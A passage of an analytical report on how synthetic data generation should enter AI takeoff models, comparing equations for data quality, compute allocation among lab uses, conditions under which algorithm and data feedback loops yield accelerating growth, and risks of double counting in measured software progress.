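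S only roughly measures how useful a teacher is, because a model trained with ten times as much compute is a better teacher even if S is the same. A modeller could replace S with the teacher's effective compute, but this would tie data quality to past training runs. The gains from a better teacher may also stop on any fixed set of problems. A better teacher can raise the acceptance rate from one in eight to one in one, which yields eight times as much data per FLOP, but after that only harder problems help.

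Filtering therefore affects this equation in several places. A higher acceptance rate, p, makes S · G more productive, though a modeller who writes p as a separate factor must take it out of S to avoid counting it twice. Checking the data leaves less compute for generating it, and if checks take more compute as the data gets better, the effect is the same as a larger ψ.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a reason to expect that data will get harder to improve. Developers can get data up to the quality of the best human work from experts, documents and existing software. Beyond that level, AI systems have to construct better examples than any they have seen, which uses scarce compute for long thinking. Forethought argues that this handicap is about the same at every later stage. In the equation, it would lower κ once and leave ψ unchanged.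 For example, if every step takes 50% longer, κ falls by a third. If each step beyond human quality were instead harder than the last by a growing margin, ψ would be larger, which has very different consequences.

AlphaGo Zero's progress stopped completely, and neither change would reproduce that. To do so, a modeller could borrow the ceiling from *GATE*'s laws for hardware and software, which multiplies the growth rate by the remaining fraction of the logarithmic distance to a maximum. If the same ceiling were applied to Q, each period would close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, as happens when the kept share halves each round.

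#### Separating data from algorithms

Fitting ψ and μ requires measuring Q separately from A. The closest published attempt is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which selected one openly published way of building a model and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. It trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

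If S were exactly A × Q, changing both would multiply S by 44. The measured combined improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Adding separate effects for data and models explained 88% of the variation in test scores, but effects that add up in scores don't necessarily multiply in compute. Some of the gap may be noise, since each combination in the full set had only one training run. Still, a modeller who multiplies separately measured gains could overstate S by a factor of about three.

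The experiment also didn't test synthetic data, and most of its text collections are selections from the same crawl of the web. So Q can rise a lot without much generation, and an equation in which only G raises Q would wrongly attribute those gains to G. Fitting the law would take a similar grid of runs with generated datasets. The experimenters would have to vary the generation compute to find μ, vary the teacher to test the link with S, and repeat both from several starting levels of quality to find ψ.

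### Which chips does generation use?

In all four equations, more generation looks harmless or good as long as the chips are free. A lab with K chips faces a budget constraint:

K = T + G + C + B + U

C is the number of chips running experiments, B the number running AI researchers and U the number serving customers or monitoring models. T and G here count chips too. When K is fixed, any increase in G has to come from one of the other four. AI 2027's forecast, which labels these shares a best guess, has them change like this for the leading company:

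| Use of compute | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers and monitoring | 35% | 23% | 17% |

Data generation starts with half as many chips as training and ends with slightly more, although its share of all chips hardly changes. Most of the chips moved away from training and serving customers go to experiments.

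Whether this division is sensible depends on the equation. With addition, moving chips between T and G doesn't change E. With the multiplier, E is highest when G gets 1/(1 + m) of the chips that the two share, which is a third if m is 2 but only 13% if m is 6.8.

Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, argues that projects building open models should put a much larger share of their development compute, 80% or more, into data. Idahl bases this on efficiency gains of 6 to 9 times from selecting, filtering and generating data. Compared with putting everything into training, an 80% share for data cuts training compute to a fifth, so a gain of 6 to 9 times leaves the project 1.2 to 1.8 times better off. That margin is thin for a single model, but Idahl also points out that data keeps its value across several generations of models, while a model is often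 out of date within months. The law for Q can represent this because Q is a stock that lasts. In the multiplier, G is the compute behind one model's data, so a modeller would have to divide the compute for reused data among several models by hand.

Moving chips from experiments to data generation slows the growth of A and speeds up the growth of Q. Suppose algorithms add 0.6 a year to the growth rate of S and data adds 0.4, with 40% of the chips on experiments and 10% on generation. The lab then moves a fifth of its experiment chips to generation, raising generation's share to 18%. With the exponent of 0.3 on experiment compute from Davidson and Houlden's median settings, growth in A falls from 0.60 to 0.56. If μ is 0.5, growth in Q rises from 0.40 to 0.54, and the total rises from 1.00 to 1.10. The move raises total growth immediately only if μ is above about 0.16. Taking chips from AI researchers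 involves a similar comparison, while taking them from training worsens the current model but improves later data.

At the moment, labs can avoid some of these choices by buying more compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Transformer reports a guess that a fifth of labs' compute goes to data generation. If that share held for OpenAI's 2026 budget, it would come to $10 billion. Data generation could triple along with the budget without taking chips from other uses. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays roughly fixed, so tripling data generation would mean taking chips from other uses.

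### Choosing an equation

| Equation | Effect of doubling G | What a modeller has to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | E rises by G's share of the total | Nothing beyond T, G and S | Wasted generation counts as capability |
| One-off multiplier | E rises once, by 2^(1/m) | m, and the range over which it holds | A better teacher makes no difference |
| Repeated rounds | Each round gives more, or rounds come faster | a and f in every round, and the length of a round | Algorithms and the lab's other uses of chips are missing |
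| Law for data quality | Q grows 2^μ times as fast at first | κ, ψ and μ, and the split of S into A and Q | One number has to describe all data |

The last weakness matters because datasets also differ in the range of skills they demonstrate, which Forethought calls coverage and distinguishes from quantity and quality. A lab could raise Q on mathematics for years without producing any examples of good judgement about which experiments to run. A model of AI research would ideally have a separate Q for each kind of skill, but nobody has the measurements to fit even one.

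Addition is good enough for counting compute but too misleading for forecasting. The multiplier is probably the best choice for a forecast of the next year or two, since a single set of training runs could estimate m and the model would gain only one parameter. It can't be used to study a feedback loop because it doesn't contain one. The repeated-rounds equation contains a feedback loop, and its quantities are the easiest to observe directly, so it is the most useful guide for experiments. The parameters of the law for data quality are the hardest to measure, but it is the only one of the four that fits into existing takeoff models without changing how they handle time, algorithms and chips.

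Modellers could narrow down those parameters without waiting for years of data. With a fixed teacher, the law implies that Q eventually rises in proportion to G^(μ/ψ). The experiment that measures m for the multiplier would therefore also give a rough value for ψ/μ, provided the datasets are large enough to show diminishing returns. If m were 6.8, ψ would be nearly seven times μ. Repeating the experiment with a better teacher would test whether useful data per FLOP rises as fast as S.

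## When does the new term add a second feedback loop?

Takeoff models already contain one feedback loop, in which automated researchers find better algorithms and those algorithms improve the researchers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this loop in its simplest form. Generated data may add a second loop, and two loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth might do so together. But generated data may instead be just another input that labs use chips to produce. In that case, it would still be worth modelling, but it wouldn't change the test for acceleration.

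The derivations and example numbers in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

### A test for a loop

Cunningham and colleagues define feedback loops broadly, as cases where a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and note that most technologies arguably qualify. A stricter test is more useful here. An output forms a feedback loop if having more of it raises the productivity of making it. Data passes this test if a lab with a better model, but the same chips, staff and existing data, can improve its data more in an hour of generation than it could before. Otherwise there is no loop, even if the data is valuable.

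A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate growth, because data gets harder to improve as it gets better, and this can outweigh the help from a better model. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for growth that speeds up without any increase in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.

Adding the generation term G, as in E = S · (T + G), doesn't create a second feedback loop. Generation raises effective compute E, but E doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a better model doesn't improve the next round of generation.

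The one-off multiplier, E = S · T · (G/G0)^(1/m), also fails to add a second feedback loop, though less obviously. Suppose a modeller lets research input depend on E instead of S, because better-trained AI researchers do better work. With m = 2 and λ = 0.7, doubling G then makes software progress about 27% faster. But this is a fixed factor, which the modeller could include in the constant θ. The ratio λ/φ stays the same, so software progress still fades if it would have faded without the multiplier.

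Repeated rounds add a second feedback loop, because the model from one round writes the training data for the next. If the amplification a and the kept share f are constant, growth neither fades nor accelerates from round to round. It would accelerate only if better models gained more from extra thinking, passed on more of that gain, or finished their rounds sooner.

Ord shows that the outcome depends heavily on the length of a round, which he calls the generation time (unrelated to generation compute). E can't become infinite by a given date, however much it rises in each round, unless infinitely many rounds fit in before then. If the first round takes 30 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 300 days. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Once they stop falling, a constant gain per round gives ordinary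 exponential growth, though possibly very fast.

The law for data quality adds a second feedback loop if μ is above zero. Modelers can also use it alongside the standard law for software to study the combined effect of the two loops.

### Two loops on fixed hardware

Suppose AI does all the research and the lab has a fixed number of chips, with constant shares for research and data generation. Algorithms A and data quality Q then follow

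(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−φ) · S^λ

(dQ/dt)/Q = κ · Q^(−ψ) · S^μ

S = A · Q

The first equation is the standard law applied to algorithms alone, so φ now measures how quickly algorithms, rather than software as a whole, get harder to improve. The second is the law for data quality from the previous section, with the fixed generation compute G included in κ.

Write gA and gQ for the two growth rates on the left. Because S is the product of A and Q, its growth rate gS is gA + gQ. In the first equation, each 1% rise in S raises gA by about λ%, and each 1% rise in A lowers it by about φ%. The same reasoning applies to the second equation, so the growth rates themselves change at the rates

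(dgA/dt)/gA = λ · gS − φ · gA

(dgQ/dt)/gQ = μ · gS − ψ · gQ

Now divide the first line by φ and the second by ψ, and add them:

(1/φ) · (dgA/dt)/gA + (1/ψ) · (dgQ/dt)/gQ = (λ/φ + μ/ψ) · gS − (gA + gQ)

The last bracket is gS, so the right-hand side becomes

(λ/φ + μ/ψ − 1) · gS

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the proportional changes in the two growth rates. As long as software is improving, gS is positive, so this sum is positive if

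λ/φ + μ/ψ > 1

and negative if the two ratios add up to less than 1. One growth rate can fall for a while as the other rises, if they start out of proportion, but in the long run total growth follows the same rule.

Suppose the return to algorithm research, λ/φ, is 0.7 and the return to data generation, μ/ψ, is 0.4. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful research and data generation. In the long run, this yields 0.7 of a doubling in algorithms (A) and 0.4 of a doubling in data (Q). Since A and Q multiply, S gains 1.1 doublings for each initial doubling.

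For a numerical example, let φ = ψ = 1, λ = 0.7 and μ = 0.4. Algorithms initially account for 65% of the growth in S and data for 35%, the proportions the equations converge to. The starting rates are the same in every column, except that "algorithms only" holds Q constant and "data only" holds A constant. With a fixed teacher, the lab keeps generating data but better models don't make generation more productive, so μ = 0.

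| Doubling of S | Algorithms only (days) | Data only (days) | Both, fixed teacher (days) | Both, improving teacher (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 108 | 31 | 30 |
| Second | 64 | 164 | 34 | 29 |
| Third | 79 | 248 | 36 | 28 |
| Fourth | 97 | 377 | 39 | 27 |
| Fifth | 120 | 571 | 42 | 26 |
| All five | 413 | 1,468 | 181 | 140 |

Growth slows when only one loop operates, with each doubling taking 23% longer than the last for algorithms alone and 52% longer for data alone. When both operate, growth accelerates, and each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last.

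With a fixed teacher, generating data doesn't add a second feedback loop. Setting μ to zero reduces the condition to λ/φ > 1, and λ/φ is only 0.7. The data still cuts the time for five doublings from 413 days to 181. But data quality now rises by the same amount every day, so its percentage growth keeps falling, and eventually each doubling of S takes 11% longer than the one before. More generation chips would raise κ and make every doubling happen sooner, but wouldn't change this eventual slowdown.

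The fixed and improving teachers give similar results at first. After five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, they are only 41 days apart. Ten doublings take 258 days with the improving teacher and 453 with the fixed one. A weak second loop would therefore be hard to detect from the speed of progress over a few months.

#### Before AI does all the research

The data loop can operate without AI taking over research. People can choose the problems and design the checks while a model writes the solutions, and a better model may write better solutions. The research loop is weaker while people still do these tasks, because a better model speeds up only part of the research.

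Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration gives an idea of how much weaker. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers. The return to research is about 1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises their capability measure by about 6.5%. Since coding agents appeared in early 2025, each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9%. The product is about 0.6, but self-sustaining acceleration requires more than 1.

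If data generation were a separate loop, its return would have to be above 0.4 to make up the difference. But the 9% relies on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They also expect the effect of each point to be rising. And the 0.6 may already include some of the data loop's return, if measured algorithmic progress includes gains from better data.

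### Links between the loops

The two-equation case is a small example of a more general model. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider a network of research sectors with two feedback loops: a technological loop, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

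Cunningham and colleagues restate this condition with a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one sector's progress per day rises when the level of technology in some sector rises by 1%. For the example with returns of 0.7 and 0.4, the matrix is

| | 1% better algorithms | 1% better data |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on daily progress in algorithms | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Effect on daily progress in data | 0.4% | 0.4% |

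Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each pass through the matrix eventually multiplies the effects. If algorithms and data both start 1% better, the first pass gives gains of 1.4% and 0.8%, or 2.2% in total. The second pass gives 1.54% and 0.88%, or 2.42% in total, which is 1.1 times as much. Every later pass also multiplies the total by 1.1, so the eigenvalue is 1.1, the same as the sum of the returns. With other values of φ and ψ, the eigenvalue and the sum can differ, but they cross 1 at the same point.

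The matrix also shows that the sum depends on the links between the two sectors. The 0.7% in the upper right assumes that better data helps algorithm research as much as better algorithms do. That may be false for the lab in the earlier example, whose data consists of mathematics solutions. If training on them makes a model better at writing more solutions but no better at AI research, the upper-right entry is zero. The eigenvalue then falls to 0.7 and growth fades, even though the returns still add up to 1.1.

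In between, suppose a fraction b of the gain from better data carries over to research, so that research input is proportional to A · Q^b. If both returns are below 1, growth accelerates only if

b · (λ/φ) · (μ/ψ) > (1 − λ/φ) · (1 − μ/ψ)

The left-hand side is the strength of the loop through both sectors, from algorithms to data and back. Here it is 0.28 · b and the right-hand side is 0.18, so b must be above 0.64. This means that doubling data quality must raise the AI's research input by a factor of at least 1.56. A modeller who adds the returns without checking this link assumes b is 1.

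Weak links can still matter in a network. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. But the simulation has more ways to grow than a lab with a fixed stock of chips, so the six-year figure isn't a forecast for the two-equation case.

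In Cunningham and colleagues' own model, data grows only through the economy. More capable AI raises output, higher output funds more data, and the data makes AI more capable. Their condition for acceleration includes a data term, much like μ/ψ here, but that term is zero if AI has no effect on output. A lab that generates its own data can skip the economic step. To represent this, their diagram would need an arrow directly from AI capabilities to data. They list a separate research sector for data as an extension for future work.

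Loops can also connect different organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback in AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is below 1, the effects of an improvement weaken with each cycle. But when organisations share improvements, the research ecosystem as a whole can be self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. The data loop can cross between companies when one trains on another's outputs, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

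### When the weaker loop decides

The returns add because S = A · Q, which makes a given percentage gain in data equally valuable no matter how good the algorithms are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that different kinds of progress combine so easily.

Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, how much research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Standard models combine them into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and treats the tasks as complements, so extra work on some of them can't fully make up for too little on others.

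Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies can raise research output to only about 6 times what the human researchers achieve alone. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Improving capability without improving efficiency isn't enough either, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and growth accelerates only if the smaller of the two is above 1.

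| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

In Tadepalli's simulations, the smaller of the two returns determines whether there is acceleration, which occurred in 49% of runs. If the returns were added together instead, acceleration would be close to certain. Efficiency had the smaller return in 80% of the simulations.

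In Tadepalli's model, a single level of technology drives both kinds of progress, so data and algorithms aren't separate, and the only compute runs the automated researchers. But the argument could apply to A and Q. Better data may mainly help models learn new tasks, while better algorithms mainly reduce the compute that existing abilities need. In the extreme case, research and generation both depend only on the smaller of A and Q. Growth then accelerates only if λ/φ and μ/ψ are both above 1. With returns of 0.7 and 0.4, data would limit progress, which would eventually fade as fast as in the data-only column.

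The two probably overlap, because generated data can also improve efficiency. For example, training a model to give equally good answers with less thinking lets the same chips do more research. If efficiency is the bottleneck, as Tadepalli thinks likely, such data would help more than data that teaches new skills.

Cunningham and colleagues give another example in which gains don't multiply. Suppose developing a model requires two steps, each using half the compute. Making one step ten times as efficient reduces total compute to 55% of the original amount, and making it a hundred times as efficient reduces it to 50.5%. If AI can improve only that step, it produces a temporary "growth spurt", which ends when the other step accounts for nearly all the compute. A data loop could stall in the same way if labs found it much easier to automate data generation than to improve how models learn from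 the data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that better data and better models together gave only about a third of the gain expected if their separate gains multiplied, though the shortfall may be partly noise. The sum condition is therefore best treated as the favourable case for a second loop, since it requires gains to multiply and to carry over fully to research.

### What different accounts assume

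Researchers disagree about whether generated data creates a loop, partly because they count different things as "software". None of the accounts below uses μ, but each implies something about it.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes two ways of training on a model's output. In the first, a lab gives a model extra time to think, collects its best work and uses it to pre-train a new base model. Ord thinks the main direct effect would be to let the scaling of pre-training "recommence" by relieving a shortage of good text. Text in general isn't scarce, since the internet has about 30 times as much as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4. On this view, generated data lets a lab use a larger T, which corresponds to a μ of zero with data as a necessary input. Generated data also helps much less on fixed hardware, where T can't keep growing.

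The second way is to repeat amplification and distillation, with each new model producing the answers that train the next. Ord says this would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement, so μ is positive here. Self-play in board games is a precedent, but in October 2025 Ord wrote that the lack of any known success with language models "should give pause".

The two cases may be closer than Ord's treatment suggests. A base model trained on synthetic text could write better text for the next base model, which would also be a loop. Its rounds would take longer, since Ord expects distillation rounds to be much shorter than the time between major pre-training runs. The effect on μ depends on whether the lab replaces the teacher with its improved student, and whether the new teacher produces better data. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of its o1 model to generate training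 data for o3. A single step like that is compatible with either case. Seeing whether generation had become more productive would take at least one more step, with o3 as the teacher.

*Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents by Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), describes something closer to a continuous loop. Developers at first got agents to plan, use tools and remember by adding prompts and scripts around a model at inference. They have since been training these abilities into the weights, largely through reinforcement learning, so that models learn from their own attempts.

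If a better model makes more instructive attempts, μ is positive. The survey predicts that models will "grow intelligence through experience", but that alone doesn't imply acceleration, because each improvement could make the next one much harder to find, which would mean a large ψ and a low return. Sang and colleagues point out that rewards are difficult to define for open-ended research, where insight and critical analysis matter. The loop may therefore be strong for tasks with checkable answers but weak for the work that would speed up AI research, which corresponds to a low b.

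Forethought puts synthetic data inside a single software loop. It expects AI companies to automate software research before chip research, partly because they can generate all the data they need to do so. So Forethought doesn't assume that μ is zero. If research and data generation have grown at the same pace, its single return, r, corresponds to the sum λ/φ + μ/ψ. Forethought's median of 1.2 could then be, for example, 0.8 from algorithms plus 0.4 from data.

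Forethought combines the software feedback loop with one in chip technology. It estimates about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress, about 65% for chip technology alone, and about 75% for the two together. A modeller could treat algorithms and data the same way, as two loops that together might sustain accelerating progress even if neither could alone. This should give much the same forecast as Forethought's single r, as long as the lab's division of chips stays the same and neither loop reaches a limit. The forecasts would differ if the lab moved chips from experiments to data generation, or if data stopped improving while algorithms kept improving.

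Chan and colleagues emphasise the opposite risk: AI research depends on both data and experiment compute, and slow growth in either could hold back software progress. But they also count better synthetic data as a software advance, so automated researchers could presumably relieve some of the data shortage themselves. Whether that would be enough depends on how much the extra generation improves the data, and on whether the improvement helps with research.

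## Is generated data already counted in measured software progress?

Researchers infer software efficiency, S, from how much less training compute a given capability takes each year. If a lab reaches last year's level with a third of last year's compute, S has tripled, whether the saving came from a better algorithm, a cleaner collection of web pages or a million GPU-hours of generated solutions. Gains from generated data would already be in S, and in any r that a modeller fits to the history of S. A separate data term would only relabel these gains, and adding its return to r would count them twice.

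Counting generated data twice can reverse a forecast. Suppose a modeller fits a single return, r, to past progress and gets 0.8, of which 0.5 came from algorithms and 0.3 from generated data. The modeller then learns about the data loop, estimates its return at 0.3 and adds it to r. The total is now 1.1, so the model predicts an explosion instead of a fizzle, although the evidence about the world has not changed. To apply the sum condition correctly, the modeller would have to subtract the 0.3 from r first.

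The arithmetic of this objection is right. Whether the objection applies to a particular estimate of r depends on what the measurement included, and published estimates differ a lot in what they include.

### What the estimates measure

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much capability rises with compute alone by comparing models within families that share the same algorithms and data. It attributes the remaining differences between models to algorithms and data, so its estimate of software progress necessarily includes the effect of data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached each capability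 level with the least training compute so far.

| Estimate | Models | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models at the frontier | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60×, with 20× expected for the next year | 2× to 200× |
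| Epoch AI, best guess of February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are wide because few models have known training compute, and a line through a few points can have almost any slope. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that at that rate, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million, per year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

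The threefold estimate probably includes very little progress from generated reasoning data, because it ends in 2023 and measures how well models predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, argues that better training data hardly affects this measure, even when it greatly improves performance on practical tasks. The risk of double counting is higher for MIRI's estimate, because it uses recent models, includes post-training and measures capability with the kind of benchmarks that reasoning traces help with.

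The r in a takeoff model can mix several kinds of evidence. Forethought reached its median of 1.2 in steps:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make AI researchers more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements such as fine-tuning and prompting (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
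| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought's starting value of 1.4 comes from image classifiers, which don't learn from reasoning traces, so it can't include their effect. Only the adjustment for post-training could. Removing that adjustment, while keeping the later reductions in the same proportion, would lower r from the median of 1.2 to 1.2/1.45, or about 0.83. Generated data could therefore account for at most about 0.37 of the 1.2, even if it produced all the post-training gains. A modeller who added a data return of 0.3 to the median could be double-counting anywhere from almost none of that return to all of it.

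That would change if the modeller updated r to match the newer estimates of software progress. Epoch AI notes that some estimates of r assume progress of 3× a year. Because r compares growth rates, a rate of 10× would multiply those estimates by log 10/log 3, or about 2.1, which is less than the several-fold increase Epoch AI expects. If progress sped up because labs began to train on generated data, the higher r already includes the data loop, so the modeller shouldn't add a separate return for it.

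### The missing teacher

Some of the gain in these studies may come from compute they didn't count, because they typically leave out the training of any larger model that served as a teacher. For example, training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, which looks like an efficiency gain of about 33 times. But DistilBERT required BERT to be trained first, so the total was 103% of BERT's training compute, for a slightly worse model. Distillation saved compute only for people who wanted a small model and could use an existing teacher.

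The same fault affects generated data, which also takes compute to generate. In an illustrative case, the old method takes 300 million GPU-hours to reach some capability, and a new student model reaches it after 10 million GPU-hours of training on generated traces. Producing and checking the traces took 20 million GPU-hours, and training the teacher model took 600 million.

| Compute counted for the student | Million GPU-hours | Measured gain |
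|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 10 | 30× |
| Also generation and checking | 30 | 10× |
| Also a twentieth of the teacher's training | 60 | 5× |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 630 | 0.5× |

The first row is relevant to someone who already has the dataset. The second gives the compute needed for another student when a lab has already trained a teacher, perhaps to serve customers. The third spreads the teacher's training over twenty uses, and the last gives the compute needed to start from nothing. The second row is usually the most useful for a takeoff model, because the lab has a teacher at every stage but has to find chips to generate each new dataset. Using that row reduces a measured gain of 30× to 10×.

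Leaving out generation compute distorts the trend less than it distorts any one comparison. If studies always left out two thirds of the compute, they would overstate each year's efficiency by a factor of three, but its growth rate would still be right. The growth rate is wrong only if the missing share changes. Suppose labs generated no training data in one year, but three years later generation took two thirds of the compute, as in the example. A measured gain of 10× a year, or 1,000× over the three years, would then be corrected to 333×, or 6.9× a year, which is a large correction but still fast progress.

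Modellers can also make the opposite mistake by including generation compute in T and then multiplying by an S from studies that left it out. For the lab from the start of this report, the consistent choices are 10 million GPU-hours × 1.5 and 11 million × 1.36, which both give 15 million. Mixing them gives 11 million × 1.5, or 16.5 million, which is 10% too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some companies' figures contain a similar error. When a lab buys more chips, its chip efficiency may fall from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. Recording that recovery as a 1.5× software gain, while also recording the full growth in chips, counts part of the progress twice.

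### Catching up and moving ahead

The formula for effective compute can also overstate what a lab can achieve through distillation. Suppose a lab's largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. It distils the resulting model into a student that reaches nearly the same level with 3% of the compute, so measured S rises about 33 times. The formula then predicts that a student trained with the full 10^25 FLOP would perform like an old-style model trained with 3.3 × 10^26, but no teacher at that level exists. As Epoch AI points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for known capabilities but doesn't give the lab access to higher ones.

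MIRI calls the first kind catch-up progress, and its estimate of 16× to 60× a year covers only that kind. A takeoff model needs the rate of progress at the frontier because it is meant to predict systems better than any that exist. Using a catch-up rate instead would treat a lab's ability to copy its best model as an ability to surpass it.

One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that distillation should give only a one-off gain, because small models would improve when a lab adopts it and then stay a constant distance behind large ones. The reply was that the teacher models keep improving. If a newer teacher produces a better student of the same size, then each year a smaller model can match a given score with less inference compute. In this account, distillation spreads progress from frontier models to smaller ones but doesn't produce it in the first place.

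A student trained on generated data may surpass its teacher's normal level if the teacher reasons for longer than usual when producing the data. But studies of software progress can't distinguish such a student from one that learned from a much larger teacher, because both score unexpectedly high for their training compute. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from the larger GPT-4.5, so the problem may extend to frontier models.

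### Better data isn't always generated data

The relabelling argument would be strongest if most software progress came from data and most of that data came from models. The first part has good support. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Epoch AI credits with the best case for it, argued in 2025 that much of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress, as labs moved from barely filtered web pages to processed and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. Labs also pay a lot for data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

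Comparing individual models makes the claim more plausible. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ in several ways, but those differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of a million. Epoch AI still isn't sure the claim fits the measurements, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

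*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which found gains of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from models, is the most direct test so far, but its data gains may not carry over to large models. Data quality matters more for small models, which have little capacity, than for large ones, which can learn from mediocre text without losing much. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on it dozens of times is worse than using a larger, slightly poorer collection. Many improvements to model design made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test with small models can't detect. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers and computer code, did worse than web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the tests mostly used multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

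*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough breakdown of another case. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post suggests that this could be the product of four factors:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
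| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| All four | 600× |

These are guesses that fit the total, and other splits would fit just as well. Even if they are right, the 8× isn't a gain from generated data like reasoning traces. Nanochat was trained on educational web pages that people wrote and software selected. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* didn't test synthetic data either. Filtering web pages takes some inference compute, which belongs in G, but far less than having a model write and check solutions. So the evidence that progress is "mostly data" is mostly about getting more out of existing human writing, where the easy improvements will eventually run out. We can infer little from it about the return to generation.

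Whether a gain from synthetic data counts as data or as an algorithm is also partly a matter of convention. A commenter on the same post would call AlphaGo Zero's progress purely algorithmic, since the program's own search produced all its training games. The commenter also pointed out that problems with checkable answers were of little use for training reasoning models until researchers invented a method that learned from them. Both the method and the data were necessary, so dividing the credit is somewhat arbitrary. A takeoff model can avoid this dispute by specifying the inputs each gain requires. AlphaGo Zero would have stopped improving without chips to play its games, however its progress is classified.

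### Gains that grow with scale

Some measured software progress may also depend on growth in training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for the estimated 22,000× gain from 2012 to 2023 with individual inventions. It compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with its main predecessor, the LSTM, by training small versions of both on the same web text. These models had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

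The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Developers' switch in 2022 to the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters also helped more at larger scales. Before then, they had trained models that were too large on too little data. Most other improvements gave roughly constant gains across scales, and these gains overlapped. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9× gain over the LSTM at small scale, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

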